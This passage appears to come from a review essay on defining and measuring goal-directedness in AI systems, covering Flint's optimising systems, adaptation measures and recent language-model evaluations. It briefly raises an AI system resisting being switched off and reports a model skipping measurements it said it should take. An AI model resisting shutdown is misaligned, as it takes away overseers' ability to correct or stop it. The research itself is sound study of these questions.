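In a second experiment, the policy stayed optimal but the task was made easier by extending the goal to more squares. The score toward the actual reward was 37.8 with one goal square, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 with two, three and four. More policies do well on an easier task, so doing well is weaker evidence that a program is aiming at the goal. The score toward the best-fitting reward stayed between 32 and 36, because the program kept going to the nearest goal squares, as if only those mattered. The search for the best-fitting reward can miss the best function. With one goal square, it found one that scored 34.3, less than the actual reward did.

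The optimal policies were fixed rules for moving from each square and would not have changed if the wind had begun to blow downward. We can therefore infer little about adaptation from their high scores. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that two policies differing only in their first move can end up in different parts of a grid and get very different scores.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" suggests that measuring behaviour under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish true goals from goals that merely fit one set of conditions. For example, suppose the cheese is always on the left in half the runs and always on the right in the other half, and a single goal and a single β have to predict all the runs. The score of the mouse that always turns left then falls from 0.69 to 0, while a mouse that learns where the cheese is and switches sides still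 scores 0.69.

This repair reintroduces adaptation and the question of which changes to include. A mouse that follows an accurate sign would also score 0.69 on these runs. An experimenter would have to also reverse the effect of its turns to lower its score.

### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an *optimising system* by where it ends up instead of by what predicts its choices. Such a system tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its *basin of attraction*, even if someone disturbs it on the way. Builders working from a blueprint are part of an optimising system, because they would rebuild a wall that someone removed overnight. A program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess is another example, because it still reaches the same answer if someone overwrites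 the guess while it is running. A satellite isn't an optimising system, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it doesn't return to the old one.

This definition excludes the rock without referring to policies, because the rock doesn't roll back into the pipe if someone knocks it out. However, a ball in a valley qualifies, as the marble in a bowl did under Nagel's account. Flint accepts this and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A barrier on the slope will stop the ball, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over. The ball and robot together can therefore withstand more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone.

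Robustness of this kind is broader than adaptation, so a system can be very robust without adapting. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the thermostat brings the temperature back up. If someone rewires the heater so that switching it on no longer warms the room, the thermostat can't correct the temperature. Both are disturbances in Flint's sense, but only the second changes the effects of the thermostat's actions.

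Flint also considers how *retargetable* a system is, which Kenton and colleagues call "redirectability". A system is retargetable if a tiny physical change can give it a new target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few memory registers can make a robot carry a vase to a different place, but no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley. A tree is an intermediate case, because giving it leaves of another shape would require changing the genes in all its cells.

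Retargetability distinguishes the robot from the ball, but it does not distinguish agents from thermostats, because turning a thermostat's dial from 20°C to 18°C is a small change that makes the room settle at 18°C. The maze network that Mini and colleagues steered by changing one number also seems retargetable, although nobody has shown that it would adapt if its moves had different effects.

Kenton and colleagues object that Flint's definition doesn't identify which part of an optimising system is the agent. It is also unclear how redirectability would help, since changing almost any variable changes the outcome. Flint thinks the question of which part is the agent often has no answer. Daniel Filan had asked whether a person's liver is an optimiser for making money, since the person couldn't earn anything without it. Flint compares this to asking whether the planet or the star is doing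 the orbiting. That response is reasonable for livers and trees, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide which of several programs on a server to shut down.

The table applies these definitions while the pipe, the heater and the cheese supply stay as they are.

| Definition | Rock | Thermostat | Mouse that always turns right | Frozen Go network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | No | Borderline | Unclear until the cheese moves | Yes |
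| Agents and devices | About even odds | About even odds | Even odds | Yes |
| MEG | Maximum score | Maximum score | Maximum score | High score |
| Optimising system | No | Yes, with the heater and room | Yes, toward the right | Yes, against weaker players |

The mouse counts as an optimising system because, if it keeps heading right along a corridor, it tends to reach the right-hand end from any starting point and to return there if someone carries it back. Under the intentional stance and the agents-and-devices calculation, the Go network is the clearest agent of the four because its behaviour is the hardest to describe without mentioning a goal. Neither MEG nor Flint's definition distinguishes the Go network from the thermostat in this way.

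### Degrees of adaptation

Another option is to keep adaptation but measure how much of it a system has. Besides the speed and effectiveness of a system's response, MacDermott and colleagues propose measuring its *robustness*, meaning which changes in the environment it adapts to appropriately, and its *retargetability*, meaning which changes in its utility it adapts to. For example, a mouse's utility changes when it becomes thirsty instead of hungry.

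The table applies speed, effectiveness and robustness to mice on the ice after the cheese supply moves from right to left. The best possible success rate is then 0.70. Before the move, the two learners made 1,000 runs at the original settings.

| Mouse | Runs before it switches | Final success rate | Would adapt to reversed ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads right | Never switches | 0.30 | No |
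| Follows an accurate sign | None | 0.70 | No |
| Averages its last 20 runs | About 11 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Averages its whole life | More than 1,000 | 0.70 | Yes |

Of the mice that respond at all, the one that follows the sign is the fastest but responds to the fewest changes. The mouse that averages over its whole life could adapt to any lasting change in its chance of success, but may die before it does. Ranking the mice requires deciding how much speed matters compared with robustness. Someone worried about a system that resists being switched off might care most about speed, because a slow system leaves people time to act.

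These measures also help with a mouse that goes left at one exact setting of the ice and cheese and right at all others. The mouse can pass the yes-or-no test, but its robustness is close to zero. Even with these measures, we must still decide what counts as an input, because the mouse with the sign counts as responding only if the sign is part of the environment.

### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

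Recent studies of language models mostly measure how well they pursue a goal that someone gives them. A model that builds a poor tower of blocks may be unable to measure the blocks accurately, or may not have taken the trouble. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these explanations with the formula

GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result given its abilities − random result).

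A score of 1 means a model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. For example, if random towers average 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and it builds 17.1 cm, its score is 0.7.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error. To estimate the model's ability, the researchers had it find the height of a single block in a separate task. They then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured as accurately as it did in that task.

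Eight models were tested in spring 2025, all now well behind the best, and none clearly reached full goal-directedness on this task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In a harder version, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results but didn't close the gap to full goal-directedness.

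A system can get a perfect score on these tasks without adapting. A simple program could measure every block twenty times and stack the two that seemed tallest. Some of the other tasks replaced the model's action with a random one with 20% probability, so the model had to repair errors caused by the random actions. This tests robustness in Flint's sense, but a fixed rule for repairing towers would be enough because the same command still usually has the same effect.

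A model can also act sensibly on a false picture of its situation, as the man who dances for rain does. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such pictures inside GPT-OSS-20B while it moved through grids toward a goal square. They first tested its behaviour and found that rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal did not significantly affect the model's performance. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. But when there was a key and no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

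Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstruction was about 70% accurate. It usually showed roughly where the model and the goal were, but showed walls poorly. On average, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were correct in the reconstructed one. They conclude that many of the mistakes came from the model's inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

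That evidence is suggestive but not strong. Some mistaken moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance, and overall the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one (about 87% versus 83%). In preliminary experiments, altering the model's internal activity changed its choices only when the researchers altered all layers at once. So it is still unclear whether the model uses the map they decoded.

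Each move had the same effect in all of these grids, so "up" still meant up in a rotated grid. Swapping the commands for up and down without telling the model would be a closer test of adaptation.

### Is there anything objective to measure?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their examples are variations on MacDermott and colleagues' mouse. In one, there is no cheese, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering. In another, a stone replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

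MEG gives a score of zero when nothing a system does can affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard recognise this, but reply that if every behaviour in the grid without cheese scores zero, all are equally goal-directed. That reply seems weak, because a zero here means only that the situation provides no evidence either way. Putting the cheese back would provide some, by distinguishing a hungry mouse, which would go to it, from a stone.

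Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' formula might handle these examples better, because it adjusts for what a system is able to do. But it does worse on the stone. Suppose random moves would get the cheese half the time. The stone can never get it, so its score is (0 − 0.5) ÷ (0 − 0.5) = 1, or full goal-directedness. If the random baseline also has to stay still, the score is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. A measure that adjusts for what a system can do won't lower its score for being unable to adapt.

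Their argument about how finely to specify a goal is more convincing. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, and it may want to eat it now or just to have it, and one can always add another condition. An experimenter can separate any two of these goals by finding a situation in which they would lead to different actions, such as replacing the cheese with another piece, but there is no end to such situations. People need to separate only the goals whose differences matter to them, so someone setting a mousetrap doesn't need to know whether the mouse would also eat cream cheese.

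Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about finding goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but a classifier trained to tell from the weights which task a network had learned did no better than guessing. They conclude that networks don't store goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The experiment shows that goals can be hard to read from raw weights, but Mini and colleagues found activity that tracked the cheese in a working network and used that activity to steer it.

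Rajcic and Søgaard think a goal-directedness score measures only how well a system fits the model someone uses to describe it. Orseau and colleagues would largely agree, since they call their own definition relative and their probabilities subjective. The scores still aren't arbitrary, because two observers who consider the same goals and rules, and give them the same weights, will calculate the same odds from the same behaviour.

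Rajcic and Søgaard would rather watch AI systems act in realistic simulations with other agents than try to score their goals. This could reveal dangerous behaviour that no one had thought to describe as a goal. But if actions have the same effects throughout a simulation, a system that would adapt to a change in those effects can behave identically to one that would not.
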